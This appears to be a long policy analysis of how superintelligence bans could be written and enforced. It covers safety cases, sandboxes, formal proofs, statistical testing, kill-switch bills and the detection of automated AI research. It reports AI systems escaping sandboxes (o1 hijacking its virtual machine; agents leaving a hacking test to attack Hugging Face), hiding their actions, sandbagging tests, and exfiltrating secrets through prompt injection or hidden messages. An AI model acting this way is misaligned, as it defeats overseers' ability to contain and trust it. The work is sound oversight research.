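The strongest arguments of this kind rely on the form of the output. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier whose last step forces its answer to lie between 0 and 1. Such a classifier can't write malware, whatever its weights are. But one meant to detect tumours could still miss them all, so this bound doesn't replace testing whether the system does its job.

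A narrow model can still be harmful. One that designs only proteins might design a toxic one, and its developer would need a separate argument to address that risk.

Miotti suggests that a developer could also narrow a general model by leaving a subject, such as chemistry, out of its training. The developer would have to guarantee that the data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked out any chemistry from the rest. The second guarantee would be very hard to demonstrate for a model trained on trillions of word fragments. The bound would also no longer hold if the model could look up a chemistry textbook online.

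The developer of a weak general model could rely on comparison instead. Under METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a developer could treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk if it was behind the frontier of, for example, early 2024, scored well below that period's best models and human experts on tests of dangerous abilities, and had no special training on chemical or biological data. This is a reasonable inability argument, but by design it does not apply to frontier models.

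### Permissions and sandboxes

A sandbox is a restricted environment that keeps a program away from other files, machines and networks. It can contain a model that nobody understands, as long as the sandbox works. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 model faced a broken hacking exercise. By Miotti's account, it got control of the virtual machine around the exercise, started a new copy of the environment and solved the problem there. It had crossed one barrier but had not left the server, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 got much further.

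Even a perfect sandbox has to let some output through for the AI inside to be useful. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that asking an AI to invent a new technology gives it a lot of influence over the outside world, because people will build what it designs. If they don't understand the design, the sandbox won't protect them from it.

Developers can also split a job between several agents so that none has everything it would need to do harm. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that reads private email, browses the web and sends messages. A malicious web page could contain instructions to send out the user's secrets. If three agents each handle one of these tasks, the secrets have to pass from one agent to another, where a filter can stop them.

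This doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. As Hyland and colleagues acknowledge, every agent can keep to its own limits while the group does something forbidden, for instance if one agent hides a secret in a message it is allowed to send. Nobody has yet worked out when guarantees about each agent imply a guarantee about the whole system.

### Formal proof

A formal proof shows that a program has some property in every possible case, and a computer can check each step. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed using such proofs for AI, an approach they called "guaranteed safe AI". It needs a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will meet the specification if the model of the world is right. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adopted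 the idea as a research goal. It also suggested extracting some of what a neural network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code that a computer can verify.

Proofs about software used to take too much expert labour for most projects, but AI can now do much of the work. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used language models to write a proof about PocketFlow, a small program for building agents, and checked it with a program called Dafny. The proof shows that the software will carry out only what the policy permits, whichever of the offered actions the agent's model picks. It makes no assumptions about the model's behaviour, so it would also hold for a more capable or more hostile model.

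The guarantee holds only if everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the verified software and the policy itself is right. It doesn't cover bugs in the operating system or the hardware, and Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in Linux that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. The proof strongly limits what the agent can access, but it doesn't limit what the model wants or what it says through permitted channels, and it can't establish that the agent tells the truth.

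Melo and colleagues describe a similar guarantee for content. A second program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one, so the system can never release a rejected output. The guarantee holds, but to block all harmful answers, the second program would have to recognise every one.

Proofs about harm in the outside world are much harder, because they need a model of that world. As *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) puts it, "the guarantees are only as good as the model". In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), a system learned the rules of small, simple puzzle environments by interacting with them, then proved claims about which goals it could reach, including claims about untried sequences of moves. But only further interaction could show whether it had learned the right rules. To prove that a chatbot will never help anyone build a weapon, a developer would need reliable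 rules for biology and human behaviour, which nobody has.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics go further and claim that such demonstrations are mathematically impossible. They usually cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

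Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The program does something forbidden only if it finds one, so it is safe if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. A procedure that could judge whether each possible program is safe would have to settle that conjecture and countless problems like it.

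Particular programs can still be proven safe under Rice's theorem. A program that prints "hello" and stops is a simple example. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from the theorem that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all of an advanced AI's possible inputs. That conclusion is too strong if it means that no such system can be proven safe. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit that no amount of computing power removes, but this too shows only that any sound method will miss some cases, not that it will miss all of them.

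Rice's theorem is therefore a weak objection to a rule that puts the burden of proof on developers. A regulator would only have to check the safety arguments it received and refuse any system without a valid one, rather than sort every possible system into safe and unsafe. Some safe systems would remain illegal because nobody could prove them safe, but this drawback would not make the rule contradictory. Melo and colleagues similarly recommend that developers build systems from parts already proved safe instead of trying to verify an arbitrary model afterwards.

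Real models also differ from the programs in the theorem, because a neural network with a fixed input size always finishes its calculation. Checking its response to every input is possible in principle but not in practice, since even a 300-bit input, about 37 characters of plain text, has roughly 2 × 10^90 possible values, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An agent that runs in a loop might never stop, but a limit on the number of steps ensures that it does. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit makes every rule checkable, although a checker that is always right must, for some programs, run for almost as long as the limit. The practical obstacles for frontier models are their size and how little anyone understands of their weights.

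### Statistical testing

Without a proof, developers mostly rely on tests. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of all tasks. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for a system that does a million tasks a day.

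| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a year, the developer would need about 1.1 billion test runs without a failure. This might be acceptable if a failure is a rude reply, but not if it is a successful attack on a power grid.

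The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a developer makes 3,000 tests by changing the names in 30 basic questions, it may have little more evidence than 30 tests would give, and the limit would be about 10%. Real users hold long conversations, and some deliberately look for requests that get past the safeguards. Test results are even weaker evidence when models can tell a test from real use. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that this had become more common by 2026.

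### The comparison with self-driving cars

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists autonomous vehicles among the products that already have safety cases. Their makers claim safety only within an operational design domain, the conditions the system is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A robotaxi company might limit its cars to mapped streets in one city when there is no snow. If it starts to snow, the car has to detect the snow and stop somewhere safe.

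The company still has to show that the car is safe inside the domain. If human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, from driving alone, that they do no worse. This is one reason a good case for safety also relies on engineering and simulation.

An agent that does a company's accounts could have a similar domain, with a fixed set of files, a spending limit and a rule to stop and ask for help if a task requires anything else. ControlAI's American brief partly adopts this idea, since it would require developers who build applications on a licensed model to declare their purposes and sectors. A public chatbot's domain is much harder to define because, unlike a car whose sensors can detect snow, a chatbot can't easily detect that an ordinary chemistry question is one step in a weapons project.

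### The case for bounded AI

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Mateusz argues that the world could get many of the benefits of superintelligence from systems deliberately built to be very good at what their jobs require and poor at whatever would make them dangerous. For example, a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs needs to understand the scientific literature and design experiments. It doesn't need to be good at persuading people or copying itself to other computers, so its developer should make sure that it isn't. Someone other than the AI would check each experiment before it began.

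Mateusz wants limits on a system's effects both inside and outside its domain, and enough warning for people to interrupt it if something goes wrong. These limits apply to the whole system, because scaffolding can add to a model's abilities and monitoring can restrict them. They also require people to understand the domain well. Mateusz therefore rules out automating alignment research as a whole, though not the parts that people can reliably check.

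The proposal works better for some jobs than for others. Mateusz would forbid a programming agent from being able to introduce security flaws deliberately. But an agent has to know what security flaws look like to avoid or repair them, so it is hard to see how a developer could remove the ability to introduce flaws and keep the ability to fix them. For programming, the bound would probably have to come from restricting the agent's access and checking its code.

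Some of the supporting evidence is also out of date. Writing in early 2025, Mateusz noted that general models had done little of economic importance and that o1 could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses well. Models seemed to have some abilities and lack others without developers doing much to separate them. General models now write most of Anthropic's code and have broken into another company's servers, so developers can no longer count on such gaps. AlphaFold is still a good example of a powerful but narrow system. However, a developer that could sell one model for every job would have little commercial reason to build dozens of narrow ones unless the law required it.

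### Whether general models could comply

One objection is that every general-purpose model would fail this requirement, so it would in effect ban general AI. The podcast's host similarly suggested that "unbounded" might just mean general. Miotti disagreed, saying that developers could in principle bound general systems but hadn't yet done so. Miotti expects better interpretability or new training methods to make this possible, though perhaps not for a full superintelligence.

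The objection is too broad, because a weak general model could pass through the kind of comparison METR makes. A frontier model might also pass in a restricted setting, such as a bank that runs it inside verified software with no internet connection. But a frontier chatbot open to anyone on any subject would have to rely on its tendency to refuse harmful requests, which nobody can currently demonstrate to the standard expected of a bridge. A frontier model with open weights would find it even harder to pass, because its developer can't control what other people connect it to or how they retrain it. For the products that most people now think of as AI, the rule would act as a ban until the science improved.

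ControlAI would probably accept this and answer that nobody would open a bridge without knowing what it could carry. That position is consistent, but its supporters should be open about the effect. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* summarises a critique from a 2025 hackathon, which faulted ControlAI's plan for vague definitions and technically unsound rules. The critique recommended an explicit moratorium on general AI until people have better tools for analysing it. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes reserving prohibitions for what a law can define clearly, above all a runaway to superintelligence, and having strong institutions manage powerful general systems.

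ControlAI does not specify the standard of proof. On the podcast, Miotti asked for "a very confident estimate" in one example and a guarantee in another. If "robust" arguments have to be guarantees, almost no frontier model could comply. If they only have to persuade the regulator, a company could submit several thousand clean test runs and a well-written document, and the ban would become an ordinary licensing system. A legislature could avoid both results by setting a maximum failure rate for each dangerous capability, with a much lower rate for helping to make biological weapons than for minor fraud. Developers would then know how much evidence they needed, though the 3/n rule suggests that tests alone would never be enough for the worst harms.

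## Three ways to write the rules

A legislature that wants to ban a dangerous kind of AI has to decide what counts as a breach. The law can apply to what a system is able to do (a capability-based rule), to what it has done (behaviour-based), or to what its developer is doing (activity-based). The choice affects how early a regulator can step in and how much a prosecutor has to prove.

### What a system can do

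The Sanders–Casar bill is mainly a capability rule. In the summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, superintelligence includes any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks. In the text introduced on 23 September, a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks to qualify, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

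The words about modification close a loophole. Without them, a developer could train a banned model, teach it to refuse certain requests, and sell it as a lawful one until somebody reversed the change. But the summary doesn't specify for whom the modification must be easy. A frontier developer can retrain a model in days, while most people who download one can't. The bill also forbids possession as well as development, so a model that nobody can easily modify today might become illegal to keep if somebody publishes a better scaffold next year, even if its weights never change.

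Capability rules also take effect late, because a breach normally shows up in testing, when the forbidden system already exists. The bill addresses this with a separate pause on training that uses more than 10^25 operations, a total developers can calculate before they start. According to Roll Call, the new department's rules would then require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

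To prove a breach, the government would need test results that experts accept. An honest developer could test a model repeatedly during training and stop at the first worrying result, though the model might already have passed the limit by then. A less honest one could test as little as possible or train the model to do badly on the tests. It could also split the forbidden abilities between several models so that no single model would break the rule.

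A loosely drafted capability rule can require almost no proof. In June, Rep. Brad Sherman of California offered an amendment that would extend a defined term in a House bill to any AI process that "may possess" certain properties. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) lists "indicator properties of ambition", among them recursively self-improving AI. Almost any system "may" have such a property, and there is no agreed test for ambition in software. The text also includes "instrumental goal presentation", presumably an error for "preservation".

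### What a system has done

Khanna's ban on models that change their own shutdown controls is a behaviour rule. A ban on breakout can be one too, although ControlAI's version refers to what an AI is "able" to do. The most detailed wording comes from the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Its examples of a "loss-of-control scenario" include a system altering its safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Under the bill, these events trigger reports and shutdown orders, but a legislature could also make them offences.

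A behaviour rule applies only after something has gone wrong, though that may be long before anyone is hurt. For example, an agent that disables its own monitoring has breached the rule even if it then does nothing else. The proof would come from logs and altered files, which courts already handle as evidence in hacking cases. No developer can be certain of complying, because nobody can yet guarantee what a frontier model will do.

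The easiest way for a developer to get around such a rule would be to authorise its agents in advance to change any safety setting, so that no change would be unauthorised. The law would therefore have to name some controls that no agent may alter, even with its operator's approval.

Lieu's bill has another gap, because it counts incidents only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its flaws.) Some exclusion is necessary, or researchers would trigger the law whenever they provoked a model into misbehaving in a laboratory. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking skills. The bill defines red-teaming as happening in "a controlled environment", which the agents had left, but it doesn't define "other structured testing", so their attack might still be excluded. The sponsors presumably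 want the bill to cover such attacks, since *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites this one as a reason for it. They could close the gap by ending the exclusion as soon as a system leaves its test environment.

### What a developer does

MIRI's draft agreement restricts research that advances towards superintelligence, such as work on better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same chips. It also restricts research that would make the agreement impossible to verify. Inspectors would rely on frontier training needing thousands of specialised chips, so this second restriction would cover research on how to train a frontier model on scattered gaming computers, even if it made no model more capable.

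An international technical body would coordinate the restrictions. An Executive Council above it would govern the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the agreement quickly. Quick changes make sense because no list written today will include all of next year's techniques. They are harder to reconcile with criminal law, which entitles people to know what is forbidden before they act. Before American agencies change a binding rule, they normally have to propose the change, invite comments and give reasons. Khan faults OpenAI's regulatory plan for leaving this process out, and a country that joined MIRI's agreement would need some equivalent.

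An activity rule can apply before training begins, and a prosecutor has to show only what people did, not what the resulting model can do. Researchers can comply in good faith with a rule that names a method, such as training a model on its own outputs. If the rule depends on an outcome, such as "advances towards superintelligence", they can't be sure of complying because they don't know in advance what an experiment will find. The obvious ways to evade an activity rule are to rename the project, use a method the rule doesn't cover, or move to a country outside the agreement.

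### One ban in three forms

A ban on AI improving AI could take any of these forms:

- **Capability:** Nobody may possess an AI system that can complete 90% of a published list of AI research tasks without human help.
- **Behaviour:** An AI system must not start or alter the training of a model unless its operator has authorised it to.
- **Activity:** Nobody may run a process in which AI systems propose changes to a general-purpose model, test them and choose which to keep, if the changed model then takes over that work.

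Suppose a large company owns a model that can complete 95% of the listed tasks, but uses it only to answer customers' tax questions. A small firm downloads a free model that can complete 30% of them. The firm has the model write its own training data, trains it on that data, tests the result and starts again with the best version.

| Form of the ban | Capable model that answers tax questions | Modest model in a closed loop |
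|---|---|---|
| Capability | Breach | No breach unless the loop takes the model to 90% |
| Behaviour | No breach | No breach, since the firm authorised the training |
| Activity | No breach | Breach once a changed model takes over |

The capability version bans the tax adviser and allows the loop. This makes some sense, because the company, or a thief, could start a much more dangerous loop just by giving the capable model a different task. But the ban would take a useful product away from customers because of something nobody has done.

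The behaviour version misses both cases, because a model that improves itself on its owner's instructions isn't disobeying anyone.

The activity version covers the loop, but it would also cover a student's weekend experiment, so it needs a size limit. MIRI's draft requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each word fragment. If the small firm's model has 27 billion weights and each round uses a billion fragments, a round takes about 1.6 × 10^20 operations. If the limit applied to each round separately, the firm could run any number of rounds, so the law would have to add the rounds together. The firm could then run about 60 rounds before reaching the limit.

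The activity version seems the best basis for the ban itself. Owners of models that can run such a loop could keep them under licence conditions, such as strong security. A behaviour rule would still be useful against systems that start training without permission.

An activity rule could also limit how much research AI does with little supervision. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A law that banned only "recursive self-improvement" might not restrict this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, notes that people often use the term for full automation, where no human intervention is needed. Under that definition, Anthropic could raise that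 share to 99% without breaking the law.

### Rules that need a measurement

Khan's June 2026 critique of OpenAI's plan, a provision-by-provision markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, shows how much a law can leave undefined. The plan would make companies assess their models for "severe risks", including cyberattacks, weapons, recursive self-improvement and loss of control. Khan found that the plan never defined "severe risk" and that recursive self-improvement and loss of control had no accepted measure. OpenAI would have a federal testing centre develop the assessment methods later, together with the companies it tests. Khan compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

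The evidence on AI research has improved since June, mainly because of METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace. But the estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and people disagree about what it implies. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the estimate.) The same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A licensing agency could hear both sides and decide, but in a criminal trial this much disagreement might be enough for an acquittal.

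The activity version avoids the problem because a court would have to establish only that the loop ran, not how much it sped anything up.

### Vagueness and fault

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to tell what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that carried a "serious potential risk" of injury. To apply it, judges had been imagining a typical version of each crime and guessing how risky it was.

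The Sanders–Casar bill could run into similar trouble. It defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, so a court might have to guess how a technology that doesn't yet exist will develop. The bill's list of six characteristics helps, but whether a system can "greatly accelerate" AI research is a matter of degree. Reason considers "automate" clearer because it has no adverb to argue about, but the word still leaves open how much of the research a system must be able to automate.

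The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Broadly, people are reckless if they knowingly take a serious, unjustified risk. Anyone training a more powerful model than last year's knows that it may have a forbidden trait, so a prosecutor could call almost any frontier training run reckless. But if the law covered only intentional violations, developers who trained such a model and hoped it wouldn't have a forbidden trait might escape punishment.

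Khanna's approach looks more workable here. According to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (2026), the Act would punish people who "knowingly deploy" an unauthorised system. An employee may not know whether a model can automate research, but can easily find out whether the agency has approved it.

None of these standards fits well when an agent does something nobody expected. OpenAI did not intend to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would have to show that particular people knew of the risk and ignored it. The warning signs in May would help the prosecution only if those people had understood them.

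An alternative from civil law is strict liability, under which someone can owe compensation without being at fault. For example, someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, however good the cage was. Strict liability could suit companies that profit from powerful agents and can insure against accidents, but it would be a poor reason to send an engineer to prison. Khanna would require extensive liability insurance before a model's release.

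### Licences, prison and publication

A regulator can change licence conditions as models improve, and can withdraw a licence without proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Sanders and Casar would use licensing as well as criminal penalties, by requiring companies to hold a charter to build or sell advanced AI once the pause ended. Khan warns that a regulator that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, which is usually a company it regulates.

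The threat of losing a licence also doesn't deter people who never applied for one. Criminal penalties are better suited to them, and to anyone who lies to the regulator or disables a safeguard. These are deliberate acts that a court can judge without deciding what a model can do.

Licensing might also win over some critics of a permanent ban. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral. A licensing agency could refuse every application for several years and still approve one later.

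Restrictions on publishing research would face a harder legal test in the United States, because the First Amendment protects speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that this protection covers computer source code. But in 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

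A ban on running a closed loop regulates conduct, so it should be easier to defend than a ban on a paper explaining how to build one. But it would leave the method available to people in countries without such a law. Model weights are harder to classify, because publishing them gives people both information and a working system.

### A duty to keep an off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act avoids most of these difficulties because it would make the largest developers keep the means to shut their systems down, rather than ban any system or research. It covers AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million, if the developer offers the technology to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

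These companies would have to be able to stop a system, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts. They would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The homeland security secretary could then order a shutdown, and the company would have to comply even while it appealed. At present the government has to rely on laws written for other purposes. The Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

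The penalties are civil fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order. When setting a fine, the secretary would consider how culpable the company was and whether it had tried in good faith to comply. A company that corrected a trivial violation within 30 days would not have broken the law. An unforeseen act by a system could lead to a shutdown order, but the company would pay a fine only if it failed in its own duties.

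An off switch is also much easier to check for than superintelligence, because an inspector can ask the company to demonstrate the switch. ControlAI supports the bill, though its US director, Connor Leahy, said the risk of extinction from superintelligence would need more work.

The bill would not stop the small firm's loop, and the large company could keep its capable model as long as it could turn the model off. A developer that used its strongest model only for internal research could argue that the bill doesn't cover it, because the model earns no revenue from outside customers. An off switch also helps only if somebody notices that it is needed. In July, OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but for more than a week it didn't know they had escaped.

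## Detecting banned research inside a developer

Suppose a country adopts the activity rule and bans loops in which AI systems improve a model that then takes over their work. From outside, a developer that broke the rule would look much like one that obeyed it. Both would run thousands of agents on the same kinds of chips and keep releasing better models. An inspector would need inside access to find out whether people or AI systems were making the decisions.

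### What a developer's records could show

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. The metrics are meant for companies and governments that want to know the answer, so most of them rely on a developer measuring itself honestly. The paper also warns that no single metric is reliable on its own.

An inspector could start by checking how the developer divides its chips between training models, running experiments and running finished models (known as inference). Research agents are finished models, so internal inference should grow as they take over more of the work. But inference also grows when a developer does more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times, or generates more synthetic training data. Such a developer could seem to have automated its researchers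 when it hadn't. IFP suggests a more direct comparison, between the computing spent on experiments that AI designed and on those that people designed.

Agent logs are more specific. Agents can leave a record of every command they run, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's. In a banned loop, the log would show an agent repeatedly editing training code, starting a run, reading the score and choosing what to try next, with no message from a person. However, an engineer's debugging agent also edits code, starts runs and reads scores, so the inspector would have to follow a chain of jobs to see who chose the next step. Agents also sometimes hide what they are doing, so even an honest developer's logs can mislead.

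Approval records should show who proposed each change and who accepted it. Chan and colleagues would have staff fill in a short survey whenever they make a major decision, such as launching a training run. Staff would report whether AI drew up the options and whether people adopted its recommendation with little change. Developers would also list the actions agents may take without approval. However, a signature doesn't show how long the person considered the decision.

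It may be easier to check who started each job. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described stages of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at the third, "pushing toward 4". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a passage describing stage four, at which "the loop is fully closed and most agents are kicked off by Claude". But agents routinely start sub-agents for harmless tasks, so an inspector would need to trace each job back to the last human instruction and see how much it left for the agents to decide.

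Staff numbers are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. If agents replace researchers, output should grow faster than headcount, and computing should take a larger share of the research budget, though that share also rises when chips become more expensive. Time-tracking software could show researchers moving from writing code to reviewing what agents wrote, but the same shift would occur at a developer that took human approval seriously, because approval requires careful review.

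A sudden jump in internal test scores could mean that a self-improvement loop is working, or that a person had a good idea. People invented the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. That was nearly two years of normal progress in one step.

The most useful record may be the one showing which model the research agents run on. If each new model takes over the agents' work soon after its training ends, half of the banned loop is in place. Developers also have good reasons to use models internally before release, including safety testing, so the inspector would need to know what the new model was doing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers have usually arrived too late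 to see this, because they tested the final version shortly before release, when a model might already have been working inside the company for months.

Even with all these records, there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* notes. Bodkin and colleagues make the same criticism of the metrics that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. One researcher in a survey they cite warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the danger people fear. A regulator enforcing the activity rule would still have to decide what pattern justifies an investigation.

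### False alarms

A large developer runs far more jobs than anyone can read, so an inspector would probably use software to flag suspicious ones. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 jobs a week and 10 of them are part of a banned loop. Suppose also that the software catches 90% of the banned jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

The software would flag about 1,009 jobs, of which only 9 would be banned, even though it sounds accurate. The other 1,000 or so are the 1% of the 99,990 lawful jobs that it flags by mistake. Checking every flagged job, at half an hour each, would take 13 full-time inspectors. An inspector who accused the developer based on one flag would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

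| Lawful jobs wrongly flagged | Jobs flagged a week | Banned jobs among them | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 109 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 19 | 9 | 47% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the tenth banned job. A developer could reduce them by running a second, different check on the flagged jobs. If that check were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about 18 jobs flagged, 8 of them banned. But the two checks would probably share some mistakes, because both are likely to flag a lawful job that resembles a banned one.

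The inspector's position is better than the table suggests, though, because proving that a loop exists doesn't require finding every job in it. If inspectors checked 100 randomly chosen flagged jobs a week, they would have a 61% chance of finding a banned one in the first week and about a 98% chance within four. Without the software, a random check of 100 jobs would have only a 1% chance each week. (This assumes that they recognise a banned job when they see one, which may mean tracing the jobs before and after it.)

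### Reporting laws

A regulator could also require developers to report how they use AI in research. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) in the House in August. Whitesides said in the announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, that Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies are handing research to AI.

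Under the bill, federal officials could sign an agreement to test a frontier model before release only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped build the model. Officials could ask for any metrics the company already keeps, an estimate of how much of that work had no human review, and the method behind the estimate. Each round of testing would also have to measure the model's ability to do AI research.

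An estimate of unreviewed work would be very useful to an inspector. But the bill doesn't require any developer to sign an agreement, and it sets no penalty for a false answer. A company that disliked the questions could decline to be tested, which would leave the government knowing less than before. The disclosures also depend on testing before release, so a model that a developer kept for its own research might never trigger them. This gap is serious because, as the sponsors point out, the public doesn't always see the most advanced systems.

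The Institute for Progress (IFP) published a broader framework of 23 recommendations on 6 August in response to the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. IFP defines "pacing" as setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encouraging a developer that crosses one to move chips and staff to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under such a policy than it does now.

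Building on work by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, IFP lists what it wants developers to disclose, including how often people review or intervene in each kind of task, how computing is divided, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. An inspector would want nearly the same records. IFP would leave their disclosure voluntary, and would legally require only information on risk management, incidents and how models are meant to behave. This suits IFP's aim of informing policy without imposing heavy costs, but a ban would need compulsory access, because the developer with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer its records.

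According to IFP, neither California's SB-53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to report confidentially to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closest to covering automated research. It would require a report on an internal model that has shown it can materially speed up or automate AI research "when unprompted". That condition could defeat the purpose, because a developer that runs a closed loop gives its agents an instruction at the start and could argue that everything they did afterwards was prompted.

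### Auditors inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a developer and see much of what its staff see. The leaders of several frontier developers called for them in September 2026, after the details of the Hugging Face attack came out. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what would make them credible. More than 100 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked for:

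- evaluators that no frontier developer owns, that do no other significant business with one, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings
- several organisations with different expertise, free to disagree in public
- publication of methods, findings and limits on access, with only narrow and temporary redactions
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
- the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff

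Developers have met these conditions only in part. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

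Outside assessors at OpenAI have much narrower access than employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can freely discuss substantive matters only with staff OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to bring OpenAI into the conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Apollo is allowed to describe the limits publicly.

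These terms might be adequate for studying a model's behaviour with a cooperative company, but they would be a poor way to enforce a ban, because a manager running a forbidden loop could leave everyone who knew about it off the approved list. Invited evaluators can also lose access when the pilot ends.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the evaluators are independent. Many belong to a small network of groups that share board members, have staff who used to work for AI companies, and grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have long worried about AI catastrophe. The chief executive of one group previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties don't show that a finding was wrong, but a company accused of breaking the law would raise them, and so would campaigners if the evaluators cleared the company.

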